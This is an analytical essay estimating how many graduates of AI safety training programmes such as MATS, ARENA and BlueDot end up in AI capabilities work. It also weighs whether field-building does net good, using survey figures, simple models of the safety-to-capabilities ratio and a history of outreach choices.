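The share of all staff is therefore a poor measure of the community's influence. A handful of early members could choose the company's structure, write its safety policy and decide whom to hire, while hundreds of later members might each affect one small part of a product. The estimate for all staff suggests that reading groups don't supply a large part of the labs' capabilities workforce, but the founders' column matters more for judging whether AI risk writing helped to create the labs.

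### What the numbers hide

Some people who came through the community no longer admit it. After FTX collapsed, Anthropic's leaders kept their distance, and ordinary members drifted away too. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a survey that Rethink Priorities ran a year after the collapse, 39% of respondents had become less engaged over the previous year. Their complaints included too much emphasis on AI, so FTX was not the only cause. The 2024 survey of the effective altruism movement had about 40% fewer respondents than the 2022 one.

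A count based on self-description would miss someone who read Ord as a student, took a lab job in 2021 and stopped identifying as an effective altruist in 2023, even though the community had the same effect on that person's career either way. The low figures for Anthropic are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Recruiters bias the figures slightly upward, because they may go to a conference to find members without being members themselves.

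Counts of current staff also miss people who have left. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's account that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. A count of community members at OpenAI that autumn would have missed them, and safety staff who were unhappy enough to leave were probably more likely than most employees to have come through the community. If a lab hired 100 members over five years and 40 left, a list of current staff would contain 60, but a study of the pipeline needs to cover all 100, including what the 40 built before they left. Some former employees moved to other labs, so adding up several companies' former employees would also count some people twice.

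Worry about AI is no longer a reliable sign that a researcher belongs to these communities. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) describes how a fear once confined mainly to Bay Area rationalists became a general subject of conversation in September 2026, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and his post got 159 million views. A few years earlier, people might reasonably have assumed that a researcher who quit for fear that AI would end humanity had read LessWrong, but now that researcher could have got the idea from a colleague, the news or their own experiments.

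Even a perfect list of members would leave open whether the community had caused their careers. An engineer might join Anthropic for the pay, make friends with effective altruists at lunch and register for the conference a year later. Another might have wanted to work on AI since childhood and found LessWrong along the way. To get from members to careers that the community caused, a count has to shrink twice:

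C = M × f × c

Here M is the number of community members at the lab, f is the share of them who met the community before choosing to work on AI, and c is the share of that group who would otherwise have worked somewhere else. Neither f nor c has been measured. If M were 300, the high figure for Anthropic, and f and c were both one half, C would be 75 people, or 5% of the staff. If c were one tenth instead, C would be 15.

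It also matters where people would otherwise have worked. Neel Nanda would probably have gone to a trading firm, so the community added a person to AI. Many engineers would have gone to Google, so the community only changed which company they worked for, and it sped up AI only if they were more useful at the new one. The formula also leaves out people who were influenced but never joined. Someone could read *Superintelligence* and take a job training models without ever attending a meetup or identifying with the community, and a survey of the community would miss them.

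## Where graduates of AI safety programmes work

Training programmes know whom they trained, so they can ask where all of their graduates went. Labs' staff lists and community surveys do not allow this. MATS has published more of this information than any other programme, and its figures imply that between about 1% and 10% of its alumni do capabilities work, depending on which figure is used.

### The MATS survey of 2024

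In early and mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which was in the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping an AI from doing harm even if its aims are bad), and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) was working on capabilities. Most of the rest were studying, working in policy or doing research on something else.

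MATS at first published 7%, based on five people. It then removed two who had not completed a programme in the period it was studying, and two who had replied only in September 2024, after it had gathered its data. Counting the two late replies would give three people out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS argued that this would mislead because several other alumni had also replied late and were not in the figures. That rule is fair, and MATS explained the correction openly, but removing four people cut the published share by four-fifths.

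MATS published how the three eligible people who ticked "capabilities" described their jobs. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and another combined alignment with pretraining there. The third worked at a start-up incubator on companies meant to improve AI safety, which most people would call safety work.

The survey's categories also overlap for safety jobs at labs. When a reader asked about these jobs, MATS answered that people on labs' safety teams had generally ticked alignment and that some had ticked capabilities as well. Someone whose safety research also makes a chatbot more popular, as Anthropic's work on Claude's character does, could reasonably have ticked either box or both.

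### The people who did not reply

If 72 people are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 in all, and about 85 did not reply. Let x be the share of those 85 who were working on capabilities. The share among all alumni is then

(1 + 85x) / 157

The survey can't tell us x, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Assumed share of non-respondents in capabilities work | People in capabilities work | Share of all alumni |
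|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 9 or 10 | 6% |
| 20% | 18 | 11% |
| 30% | 26 or 27 | 17% |

There are reasons to expect x to be higher than 1.4%. Someone who accepted a stipend and months of mentoring from a safety charity, and then went to train models, may be reluctant to fill in its questionnaire. People who have left the field are more likely to have lost touch. But safety researchers with a paper due may ignore the email too, as may people who are out of work and embarrassed about it.

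Two of the late replies to MATS came from people who ticked capabilities, and survey researchers sometimes assume that people who answer late resemble those who never answer. MATS said only that there were "several" late replies. If there were, say, ten, the capabilities share among them was 20%, and applying that share to the people who never answered would put the share for all alumni at about 11%. Two people are far too few to support an estimate, but they suggest that the 85 who did not answer differed from the 72 who did.

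In a later survey, conducted in 2025, MATS received 123 replies from alumni of a wider range of intakes. According to its analysis, the respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni, so the results are best treated as an upper limit on the programme's impact. The analysis sorts employers into groups such as AI safety organisations, frontier labs, government and academia, but has no category for capabilities work, so it doesn't show how many alumni do such work. It also puts 94% of respondents from the latest intake at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs, so either the groups overlap almost completely or there was a coding error.

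### Eight to one

In 2026, in the online discussion that followed Bergal's defence of field-building, a commenter used the 2024 survey to reassure a critic, calculating that MATS sent about three people into capabilities for every hundred it sent into safety, excluding independent researchers. Someone from MATS replied that, according to the programme's longitudinal career data, which track the same people over time, its alumni held safety and capabilities roles in a ratio of 8 to 1, or 12.5 in capabilities for every hundred in safety.

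Ryan Kidd probably wrote the reply, since it referred to "our alumni" and answered a comment that had recommended one of his posts. Kidd was co-executive director of MATS from 2022 and became its chief executive in 2026, so he would have seen the data. The figure is also more credible because it made his programme look worse than the number already in circulation did. But the reply didn't include a headcount, a date or a definition of either kind of role.

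In its call for applications to the summer 2026 programme, MATS wrote that 446 fellows had taken part over four years and that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. If the ratio of safety to capabilities workers were 8 to 1, about 10% of alumni would work in capabilities, or about 45 people if the share held for all 446, and the remaining 10% would be doing something else. In the 2024 survey, 56 people worked in safety and one in capabilities, a ratio of 56 to 1. Adding the two late replies lowers the ratio to about 19 to 1.

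The gap between 19 or 56 to 1 and 8 to 1 could have arisen partly because MATS had trained several more intakes and early alumni had had two more years to change jobs. The methods probably differed too. In 2024 MATS told the reader who had asked about lab jobs that it was separately researching where every alumnus had ended up, since the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. If the 8 to 1 figure came from that research, it covers people who never answered the survey. If about 17% of the 85 alumni who did not respond worked on capabilities, capabilities workers would have made up 10% of the original 157. That 17% is well within the range of the table.

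The classification may also have changed. Respondents chose their own label in 2024, but anyone searching public profiles has to label them. An engineer who trains models at Anthropic because she thinks a careful lab should be at the frontier might call her work alignment, while an outsider would call it capabilities. Nobody has published the data behind the ratio, so how much each explanation contributed is unknown. Even so, 8 to 1 is the better guide to where alumni work now, because it is newer and probably counts more of them. Whether 8 to 1 is good enough depends on the net-neutral ratio.

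MATS's headline figure has since fallen from 80% to 75%. By September 2026, the programme's home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, listed 631 participants and put the share of alumni working in "AI alignment, transparency, and security" at 75%. Applying the same ratio to that share would put about 9% in capabilities and leave 16% for everything else. The fall isn't good evidence of a drift into capabilities. With 185 more participants in less than a year, the alumni probably included more people who were still looking for work. The page also lists employers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and non-profits such as Redwood Research, but not the number of people at each or the teams they joined.

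### Nine fellowships counted from outside

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* avoids the problem of non-response because Clay looked people up himself, collecting the profiles of 647 current and past participants in nine fellowships. The largest groups came from MATS (218) and GovAI (118), a research organisation that works on AI policy. Replying to a reader's question, Clay said he had estimated the previous summer that 4.5% of the fellows, or around 30 people, worked for frontier labs, excluding anyone explicitly on a lab's safety team.

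Clay counted people who worked at frontier labs, not people who did capabilities work. His 30 could include a lab's policy staff, lawyers or recruiters, and he left out people who build AI at start-ups or at technology companies that aren't frontier labs. His total also included people still doing a fellowship, who had not yet had a chance to join a lab. If there were 100 of them (an invented number), the share among graduates would be 5.5%.

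The mixture of programmes matters more. GovAI, Talos and IAPS train people in policy, and Tarbell trains journalists, so few of their graduates could train a large model. These four programmes account for 213 of the people in the dataset, about a third. If none of the 30 came from them, the rate for the other five programmes would be about 7%. If all 30 came from MATS, its rate would be 14%.

That upper limit allows a rough check on the 8 to 1 ratio. If 10% of MATS alumni worked on capabilities, that would be about 22 of the 218 in Clay's data. This fits his total of 30 only if most of the 30 had been through MATS, or if many of MATS's capabilities workers were at companies he didn't count as frontier labs. Both are plausible, since MATS is the largest technical programme on his list, so the two estimates are compatible, although neither confirms the other.

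Clay used AI tools to extract information from the profiles and his own judgement to decide who worked in safety, which he described as "eyeballing it a bit". He advised readers to take the results as a rough indication. Public profiles often don't show whether someone works in safety. For example, Anthropic gives many of its researchers and engineers the title "Member of Technical Staff". One MATS alumnus with that title works mainly on alignment, and another planned to take it to join a team that deliberately builds misaligned models for study, but someone who speeds up training runs could also have it.

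The dataset also shows that adding together different programmes' results would count some people more than once, since each programme can fairly claim the same person as a success. Clay found that 21.5% of the fellows in his dataset had done at least one other fellowship. Seven people had gone directly between MATS and ARENA, a bootcamp in London, and 13 between MATS and SPAR, a part-time research programme. Because 11% of the fellows went on to another fellowship, some of those counted as working in safety may only have been between temporary positions.

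### Courses, bootcamps and university groups

BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches introductory courses on AI safety, has unusually good data on one early course. In 2022 its future staff, then working for an effective altruism group in Cambridge, offered 342 people places on a course about alignment. They estimated that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. In 2024 they looked everyone up online and sent out a survey, and concluded that 123, a little over a third, were working on it roughly full-time.

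They checked the other 219 profiles for signs of safety work but published no figure for how many of those people worked on capabilities. If one in ten did (an invented share), that would be 22 people, and the course's ratio of safety to capabilities workers would be between five and six to one. A lower ratio than MATS's would not be surprising, because a short course that admits hundreds of people has less influence over their later choices than a research programme with a mentor for each participant.

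ARENA teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to work on safety. Its September 2025 programme had 27 participants. On the last day, four had confirmed offers of full-time safety work, and 23 were applying for such jobs or planning to. One person belonged to neither group. In an earlier round with 33 participants, two had come to think safety work was not for them.

These figures describe participants' intentions at the end of five intense weeks with people who shared their interest, when hardly anyone would say they planned to build larger models. ARENA surveyed participants before the first day and on the last, so its report doesn't cover the jobs they later took. Data on those jobs would be useful because the course teaches people to build and train the kind of network that chatbots use and to improve it with reinforcement learning. ARENA acknowledges that these skills apply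 equally to general AI development, and it tries to choose people who are likely to use them for safety.

Policy programmes have published less about where their graduates work. In its 2025 annual report, GovAI names Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute among the places its alumni went. A policy fellow who joins Google DeepMind probably does not train models but may help the company persuade governments to allow the training, so it would be hard to decide whether the job counts as capabilities work even with a full list of names.

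University groups have the weakest data, even though they were the influence that people in Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey named most often. Khire, yix and colleagues (2026) report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that more than 15 members found AI safety roles that year, and call it an outlier. Like the survey, this count leaves out members who took other jobs. No university group seems to have published how many of its members went into capabilities work. It would be difficult to find out, because a student may come to a few dinners, graduate two years later and lose touch with the group.

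### How careers change after a programme

All of these figures describe one moment, and people in this field change jobs often. According to the MATS home page, Thomas Larsen took part in the programme in 2022 and 2023, continued his research at MIRI, left to found an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, and then became a researcher at the AI Futures Project. All of those jobs count as safety work. But someone else could change jobs as often over four years and spend one of those years in capabilities work, and a survey would record this only if it took place that year.

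Independent researchers' situations are the most likely to change. They made up 29% of the 2024 respondents, and many depend on grants that last a few months. One respondent had tried working on short-term grants, found it too stressful, and begun to doubt that they would make a difference.

MATS followed up with the scholars who had stayed on for a further four months of research in 2024. Eighteen of the 36 replied about five months after the programme. Of these, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some work related to it. The other 17%, three people, had not found a job. One scholar had joined a frontier lab in a technical role unrelated to safety.

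Most of the scholars had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS couldn't identify anyone who had planned to and clearly succeeded. At the end of the programme, their second choices included technical jobs in capabilities and general engineering. MATS blamed the unemployment partly on a shortage of safety positions. This suggests that some graduates may go into capabilities work because they run out of money and take the job that is available, even if they are just as worried about AI as before. If so, the number who end up in capabilities depends partly on how many safety jobs exist, which a training programme doesn't control. The evidence covers only 18 people, though, and the labs have hired heavily since.

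Nobody has published data on what happens to alumni inside the labs. People there can drift from safety into capabilities work, or help with it for a while as Ethan Perez's team did, and leave little public trace. One of the 2024 respondents, who was about to start safety research at Anthropic, was also looking forward to gaining engineering experience at a frontier lab and building savings. Those are sensible reasons to take the job, but they would also make it easier to leave safety later. Clay wrote that his data could help show what share of fellows are still in safety after one, two and three years, but he has not published the figures.

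### What alumni would have done otherwise

Figures on where MATS alumni work don't show on their own whether the programme increases or reduces the number of people in capabilities. For example, if 10 out of every 100 alumni do capabilities work, MATS has added eight people if only two would have done that work without the programme, but has removed five if 15 would have.

The evidence about what participants would otherwise have done comes entirely from their own guesses. MATS asked the 63 scholars in its winter 2023–24 programme what they might have done that winter instead, and allowed several answers. About 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% said working at a technology company on something other than alignment. Some of that 21% would presumably have been building AI. One alumnus in the 2024 survey, who had left a machine learning job to join MATS, thought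 they might have become a better engineer by staying.

Another respondent believed they would not have gone into technical research without MATS. They put the chance that this was a good thing at less than 70%.

The Cambridge organisers came closest to estimating the effect of a whole course on people's careers. They compared applications from 2022 with what the applicants were doing two years later. Of the 105 people who had started working on safety since then, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to. The other 20 had given different plans or none, and the organisers believed that most of them would not have entered the field without the course. They credited the course with bringing in fewer than a fifth of its new safety workers and helping the rest start sooner. They did not make the same comparison for capabilities, by counting people who applied with other plans and then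 took jobs training models.

In September 2026, MATS advertised for someone to build a reliable system for tracking its fellows' careers. MATS's *Impact Analyst* (2026) says the programme directs tens of millions of dollars a year towards research, that its understanding of its own impact is "more qualitative than it should be", and that it wants to measure impact against what would have happened otherwise instead of counting outcomes.

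A randomised trial would be the cleanest way to do that. Kidd has discussed what MATS could learn by holding a lottery among applicants for an intake of more than a hundred people and comparing the applicants' careers six to eighteen months later. He thought the main risk would fall on "broader civilization" rather than on the participants, presumably because a lottery would turn away some of the best researchers.

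One such trial would probably be too small to settle the question about capabilities. Suppose that MATS admitted 100 applicants by lottery and turned away 100 others, and that 10% of the first group and 5% of the second went into capabilities work. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, would be

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 100) ≈ 0.037

or 3.7 percentage points. The real difference of five points would be too close to that to distinguish from luck. For an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, MATS would need about 430 people in each group, or between three and four intakes of the size it had in the summer of 2026.

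## Weighing a new safety researcher against a new capabilities researcher

People who defend field-building usually accept that some of those they train will end up making AI more powerful. They argue that the rest more than make up for it. If a programme sends S people into safety work and C people into capabilities work, it does more good than harm when

S × R > C

The net-neutral ratio, R, is the number of added capabilities researchers whose harm one added safety researcher offsets. MATS reported eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities, so its alumni would do harm on balance only if R were below 1/8, meaning that one capabilities researcher did more than eight times as much harm as one safety researcher did good. A book that sent four readers to train models for every one it sent into safety would need an R above four to do good on balance. The exact value of R therefore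 matters much less for a selective programme than for a bestseller.

### Published estimates

In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (May 2023), Ryan Kidd of MATS put R at 5 to 10, weighing one more median MATS scholar working on safety against 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers. Most capabilities researchers, he wrote, "do pointless stuff like image generation", and he thought safety research had more easy discoveries left. Even if an intake produced one to five capabilities researchers, which he considered very unlikely, he expected the other scholars to do far more good. His forecast of capabilities researchers now looks too low. If 10% of alumni do capabilities work, as the eight-to-one figure implies, the 63 scholars of winter 2023–24 would include about six.

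By 2026 the estimate of R had risen at least tenfold. The MATS reply that gave the eight-to-one figure, in the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, put R closer to 100. Its writer, probably Kidd, thought 10 "isn't crazy" and gave no reasons for either number. The most likely reason for the higher estimate is Bergal's point that AI is now too crowded for one more engineer to change much.

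A university organiser in the Boston area had already made this argument in June 2023 in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* ("CB" is community building), guessing that excitement about AGI had pushed R above 10. The organiser also guessed that university groups produced about one unit of capabilities work for every 20 of safety work, but admitted, "I don't really trust my numbers". A commenter expected the true figure to be worse than one in ten, and pointed out that most students affect either field only years after they join a group.

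### Deriving a value for the ratio

None of these estimates comes with a calculation, but a 2023 argument about a related question provides one. Conjecture, an AI safety company, had criticised Paul Christiano and others in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. One reply, apparently by Christiano, set out a simple model of how much harm safety researchers do by advancing capabilities. Rearranging that model slightly gives R.

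Let a be the number of safety researchers as a fraction of all AI researchers. Christiano used 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety. Let w be the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month, divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month. He guessed 10, because faster AI also leaves less time for everything else people do to prepare for it.

If there are N researchers in AI, one more in capabilities speeds that work up by 1/N. One more in safety speeds safety up by 1/(aN), which is a much larger fraction because the field is small. Dividing the benefit of the second by the harm of the first gives

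R = (1/aN) ÷ (w/N) = 1/(a × w)

With w at 10, R is 10 if safety researchers are 1% of the total and 1 if they are 10%. Christiano called his inputs conservative, meaning that he had erred towards a larger estimate of the harm. He also thought that researchers account for less than 30% of the progress towards powerful AI, with the rest coming from causes such as better chips, investment and experience with products. If so, each capabilities researcher does less than 30% of the harm assumed above, and R rises to at least 33 in the first case and 3 in the second.

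Getting R to 100 from a = 1% and w = 10 takes a further assumption, such as that the median capabilities researcher contributes a tenth as much as the average one, which is roughly Kidd's point about image generation. That may well be true of a capabilities researcher picked at random, but people who leave a safety programme for capabilities work are a different group. The 2024 MATS survey counted one person in capabilities work, and two more replied too late to be included. Two of those three worked at least partly on pretraining at Anthropic. If such a person contributes ten times as much as the average capabilities researcher, R falls from 10 to 1.

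Christiano expected w to rise as governments and the public began responding to AI, because each lost month would then mean more lost preparation. The value of time has therefore risen since 2023, which lowers R, but the number of capabilities researchers has also grown, which raises it. MATS would still pass comfortably at R = 1, but a programme with one graduate in safety for every two in capabilities would not.

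### The neglectedness argument

A commenter on Bergal's defence of field-building offered a simpler case with made-up numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS sends 500 people into each field, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 10,500:1,500, or 7:1, even though half the graduates went into capabilities work. Safety is the more neglected field, so each newcomer adds proportionally more to it.

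The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that the ratio between the two groups is what matters. In the example, safety grew by 50% and capabilities by 5%. If w is 1, so that equal percentage gains cancel out, the programme did a great deal of good. If w is 10, the harm is 5% × 10 = 50%, which equals the benefit, so the programme had no net effect. If w is above 10, the programme did net harm even though the ratio improved. Someone who replied to the Boston organiser made the same assumption when they proposed that field-building should simply avoid worsening the current balance, which they put at about 20:1.

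Whether w is near 1 or near 10 depends on what limits preparation for powerful AI. Suppose that AGI is ten years away and that 5% more capabilities researchers make progress 5% faster. AGI then arrives in about 9.5 years, nearly six months sooner, but total safety research rises from 10,000 researcher-years to about 14,300. Anyone who thinks preparation is limited by the number of safety researchers should accept that trade.

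However, extra researchers can't speed up some kinds of preparation. Adding 500 of them doesn't make a legislature pass laws faster, and some experiments can't begin until others have finished. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI systems can themselves help with safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Losing six months might then set safety research back more than the extra researchers could make up for.

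The example also makes MATS look worse than the data do, as the commenter said. With eight graduates going into safety for every one going into capabilities, 1,000 graduates would split into about 889 in safety and 111 in capabilities. Safety would grow by 89% and capabilities by 1.1%, so w would have to exceed 80 for the programme to do net harm. The figure of 1,000 safety researchers is close to the published estimates. The figure of 10,000 capabilities researchers is much less certain, because it depends on whether one counts the staff of a few frontier labs or everyone who does AI research.

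### Safety work that makes models more useful

All these sums count a safety researcher as someone who advances safety alone. Yet a company can sell a model that follows instructions, and much safety work consists of getting models to do that. The critics' point fits into the formula as a third quantity, b, the amount by which one safety researcher speeds up capabilities as a side effect, measured in capabilities researchers:

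R = 1/(a × w) − b

Christiano guessed that b was about 0.1. He thought others in the safety community would guess closer to 1, or closer to 10 for alignment research they considered good. The choice of b makes a very large difference, as these values for w = 10 show.

| Side effect on capabilities, b | R if safety is 1% of researchers | R if safety is 10% of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.9 |
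| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | −9 |

A negative R means that a recruit to safety does harm on balance, so recruiting more of them only adds to it.

The main example in this argument is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method of training on human preferences that Christiano helped develop and OpenAI used for ChatGPT. People prefer clever assistants, so a model trained to produce answers that people prefer becomes cleverer. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls such side effects "capabilities externalities" and recommends that safety researchers measure their effect on general abilities as well as on safety, and show that they have improved the balance between the two.

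In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of a dozen capabilities tests into a single score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely that score tracked the models' results on safety tests. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations for how well they match human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. The capabilities tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so these two measures of alignment behaved like two more measures of capability.

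The correlations don't give a value for b, because a larger model can score higher on every test without any safety researcher having worked on it. They do show that a team paid to raise such scores could succeed by doing capabilities work and calling it safety. Other safety work is easier to separate from capabilities work. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* gives the example of anomaly detection, spotting inputs unlike anything the model has seen, and reports that researchers can improve it with hardly any gain in general ability. A field-builder who steers people towards problems of that kind can expect a smaller b.

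Christiano's replies to the charge against RLHF included his view that simpler training on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT caught on because it was free, easy to use and built on a better underlying model. Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, pointing to a chatbot Microsoft released in early 2023. One outsider guessed that it had been trained without RLHF, and Habryka judged its behaviour too bad for a viable product. If the guess was right, RLHF mattered commercially, though one example isn't enough to tell how much.

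Christiano also said that other developers would have adopted the method before long. A commenter objected that in that case his work had done no good either. Christiano answered that bringing something forward has a real effect, whether good or bad. That seems right, so a defender of safety work can't use "somebody else would have done it" to dismiss the harm while still counting the whole benefit.

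Christiano's most unusual reply was that speeding AI up now slows it down later, because discovering early what models can do leaves a smaller backlog of abilities to exploit in a sudden rush. Suppose the world loses a year now and gets half a year back nearer the time of dangerous AI. If time then is twice as useful to safety researchers, because they can study the dangerous systems themselves, the two effects cancel. Conjecture replied that using up the backlog is itself faster progress, and that nobody knows which abilities are safe to uncover. Even Christiano thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3.

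Conjecture made a weaker argument about compounding, that a small advance early on an exponential curve grows into a large one. A safety researcher who had worked at DeepMind pointed out that the time saved stays the same. If capabilities double every year and a discovery adds 5% at once, every later milestone arrives about 26 days sooner, whether the discovery came this year or five years ago. Conjecture answered that early discoveries also attract investment, which is a better argument but needs its own evidence.

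Christiano suspected that many people who call safety research harmful actually doubt that it makes AI safer. If they are right, the first term in the formula is close to zero, and no reduction in b could justify recruiting.

### Why typical recruits are a poor guide

Kidd's ratios compare median researchers, but a few people may account for most of the effect on either side. Suppose that a programme sends 400 people into safety and 50 into capabilities, and that R is 5. Measured in capabilities researchers, the programme comes out ahead by

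400 × 5 − 50 = 1,950

Now suppose one of the 50 founds a lab that speeds up AI as much as 3,000 added researchers would. The total becomes −1,050, although 449 of the 450 recruits matched the median prediction.

OpenAI and Anthropic are real counterparts to the invented lab, though how much either sped up AI depends on how soon a substitute would have appeared. Christiano has guessed that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 made him one of the 100 people who most accelerated AI, but not one of the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. In a field of 10,000 people, three tenths of a percent is the share of 30 average researchers, yet any tally would have counted him as a safety recruit.

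When judging a past programme, we must count the full harm of a lab that someone did found, but when deciding whether to fund a new one, we should multiply that harm by the chance that it happens. If the programme above has a one in ten chance of producing such a founder, the expected loss is 300 researchers, which leaves the programme 1,650 ahead. To cancel the benefit, the chance would have to reach 65%, or the lab would have to be worth 19,500 researchers at a one in ten chance. Somebody could believe that field-building did net harm in 2015 and still reasonably fund it now, when a new lab would join a crowded field.

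Exceptional people also go into safety. Marius Hobbhahn started Apollo Research after MATS, and at R = 5 a founder who did as much good as 600 ordinary safety researchers would offset the 3,000-researcher lab. But a safety organisation usually relies on donations to grow, whereas a successful lab can use sales and investment to hire thousands. Exceptional people therefore probably have larger effects in capabilities, unless a safety researcher discovers something that every lab adopts.

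Some influential recruits do harm without building AI. Bergal acknowledges that field-building can empower people who make the whole field worse, and she counts Sam Bankman-Fried's actions among its substantial harms. She still thinks the work has been very positive overall. Habryka expects some types of programme to be predictably excellent and others predictably terrible. If so, even an accurate average across all of them would be a bad guide to any one type.

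### People who would have gone into AI anyway

The rule S × R > C compares a programme with a world in which none of its graduates worked on AI at all. A fairer version counts only the difference the programme made:

R × (S₁ − S₀) > C₁ − C₀

Here S₁ and C₁ are the numbers of people working in safety and capabilities after the programme, and S₀ and C₀ are what those numbers would have been without it. In 2023 Kidd wrote that the median MATS scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and that only 10% were undergraduates. He believed that most would have gone into AI regardless.

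If so, the programme may remove people from capabilities work. Suppose 100 scholars finish with 80 in safety and 10 in capabilities, and that without the programme 30 would have worked on safety and 40 on capabilities (the 30 and 40 are invented). The programme has then added 50 safety researchers and removed 30 capabilities researchers, so it helps at any positive R. A participant in another LessWrong discussion went further, arguing that persuading a capabilities researcher to do even useless safety research slows AI down. Someone replied that a crowd of people doing useless research would teach newcomers to do the same.

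The sum about the 100 scholars changes if some capabilities researchers speed up AI more than others. The 40 might have had ordinary jobs improving image generators, while the 10 use their new skills and contacts to join frontier labs. If each of those 10 speeds up AI as much as ten ordinary researchers, the programme has raised the total from the equivalent of 40 ordinary researchers to 100, and R must be at least 60/50 = 1.2 for it to break even. Recruiting people who were already heading for AI can therefore still do harm, because the programme can change which AI jobs they get. The commenter who gave the neglectedness example added that capabilities researchers who know about safety may be more willing to move to safety work, or may instead use what they learned to build stronger models.

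Books and videos reach more people who had no plans to work on AI. For this group C₀ is close to zero, so nearly everyone in it who ends up training models counts as an additional capabilities researcher.

### Measurements and guesses

Most of these inputs have never been measured.

| Input | Figures in use | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Safety alumni per capabilities alumnus at MATS | 8, or 56 in the 2024 survey | Counts, one with no published method and one with 46% replying |
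| Safety researchers as a share of AI researchers, a | 1% to 10% | A rough headcount of safety staff, and a guess at everyone else |
| Weight on lost time, w | 1 to 10 or more | Judgement |
| Side effect on capabilities, b | 0.1 to 10 | Judgement; only the overlap between tests has been measured |
| Graduates who would have entered AI anyway | "Most" at MATS | Staff opinion, and scholars' guesses about themselves |
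| Chance that a recruit founds a major lab, and its effect | No estimate | A handful of past cases |

Researchers could improve some rows with ordinary effort. MATS could publish the employers and roles behind its eight-to-one figure, and someone could count AI researchers by type of work. But a survey can't measure how many months of preparation a new safety researcher is worth, because that depends on how dangerous AI turns out to be and what would make it safe.

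People who have thought about this for years are unsure whether AI safety work does more good than harm. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, puts the chance that it has done more good than harm at about 60% and says he would change his mind easily. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, who thinks AI safety is a great cause to work in but doubts that the odds of doing good there are as good as 51 to 49.

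## How field-builders have changed outreach and selection

When the odds are that close, modest changes in whom field-builders reach, whom they admit and where they send people could decide whether field-building does good. Field-builders have changed all three since the early 2010s, sometimes because they feared adding to capabilities work and sometimes for other reasons.

### Keeping the subject quiet

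The oldest precaution was to avoid mass publicity. According to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 article in Transformer, the reasoning was that a small group of very able people could prevent a disaster by dealing directly with researchers, executives and officials, whereas public attention might "inadvertently spark an ill-fated race towards superintelligence" by alerting more people to the possibility of building it.

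The article quotes nobody from the early years who gave that reason, and people gave different ones in discussions at the time. In *MIRI strategy*, a LessWrong thread about Yudkowsky's institute, somebody proposed writing a document that an average college graduate could follow, testing it on readers and asking every donor to forward it. Someone replied that pamphlets "work for wells in Africa" but not for MIRI, whose ideas were too far from what most people already believed. The reply added that Yudkowsky had appealed directly to people in the institute's early years and had found a few good ones among many less useful ones. In a similar discussion, one participant wanted the public to start worrying. Another answered that frightened people might go after companies like Google, and that the people to convince were those who might build an AGI themselves.

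In October 2013, Karnofsky asked Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser whether they were "targeting the right group of people," according to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). He suggested that they had two goals, to do useful work and to attract the right community. Yudkowsky replied, "I guess so," and said he had never had much hope of walking up to some AGI project thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world, and handing over results that would make its AI safe.

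Ben West remembered thinking that worries about a race were silly, so some people in the movement did have them. But the main reason given in these discussions for staying small was that most of the public wouldn't understand or wouldn't help.

Small audiences were still risky, because many of the people in them could build AI or fund it. The Singularity Summits, for example, reached hardly any voters but put DeepMind's founders in touch with Thiel. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a conference reaches 1,000 people, 50 of whom could start or staff a lab, and a television programme reaches a million, 500 of whom could. The programme alerts ten times as many potential builders, but it also alerts 999,500 other people who can vote on AI policy.

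Transformer concluded that the caution had not been paranoid, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller and partly motivated OpenAI's founding. But the book also shows that the movement never kept quiet consistently. A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* distinguished Yudkowsky's decision to try to build a friendly AI from his decision to talk loudly about the danger, which also told people how important superintelligence would be. The commenter attributed the introduction to Thiel to the talking. On that view, the institute could have done its research and caused less acceleration. However, the commenter had not been around at the time and called a quarter of the comment devil's advocacy.

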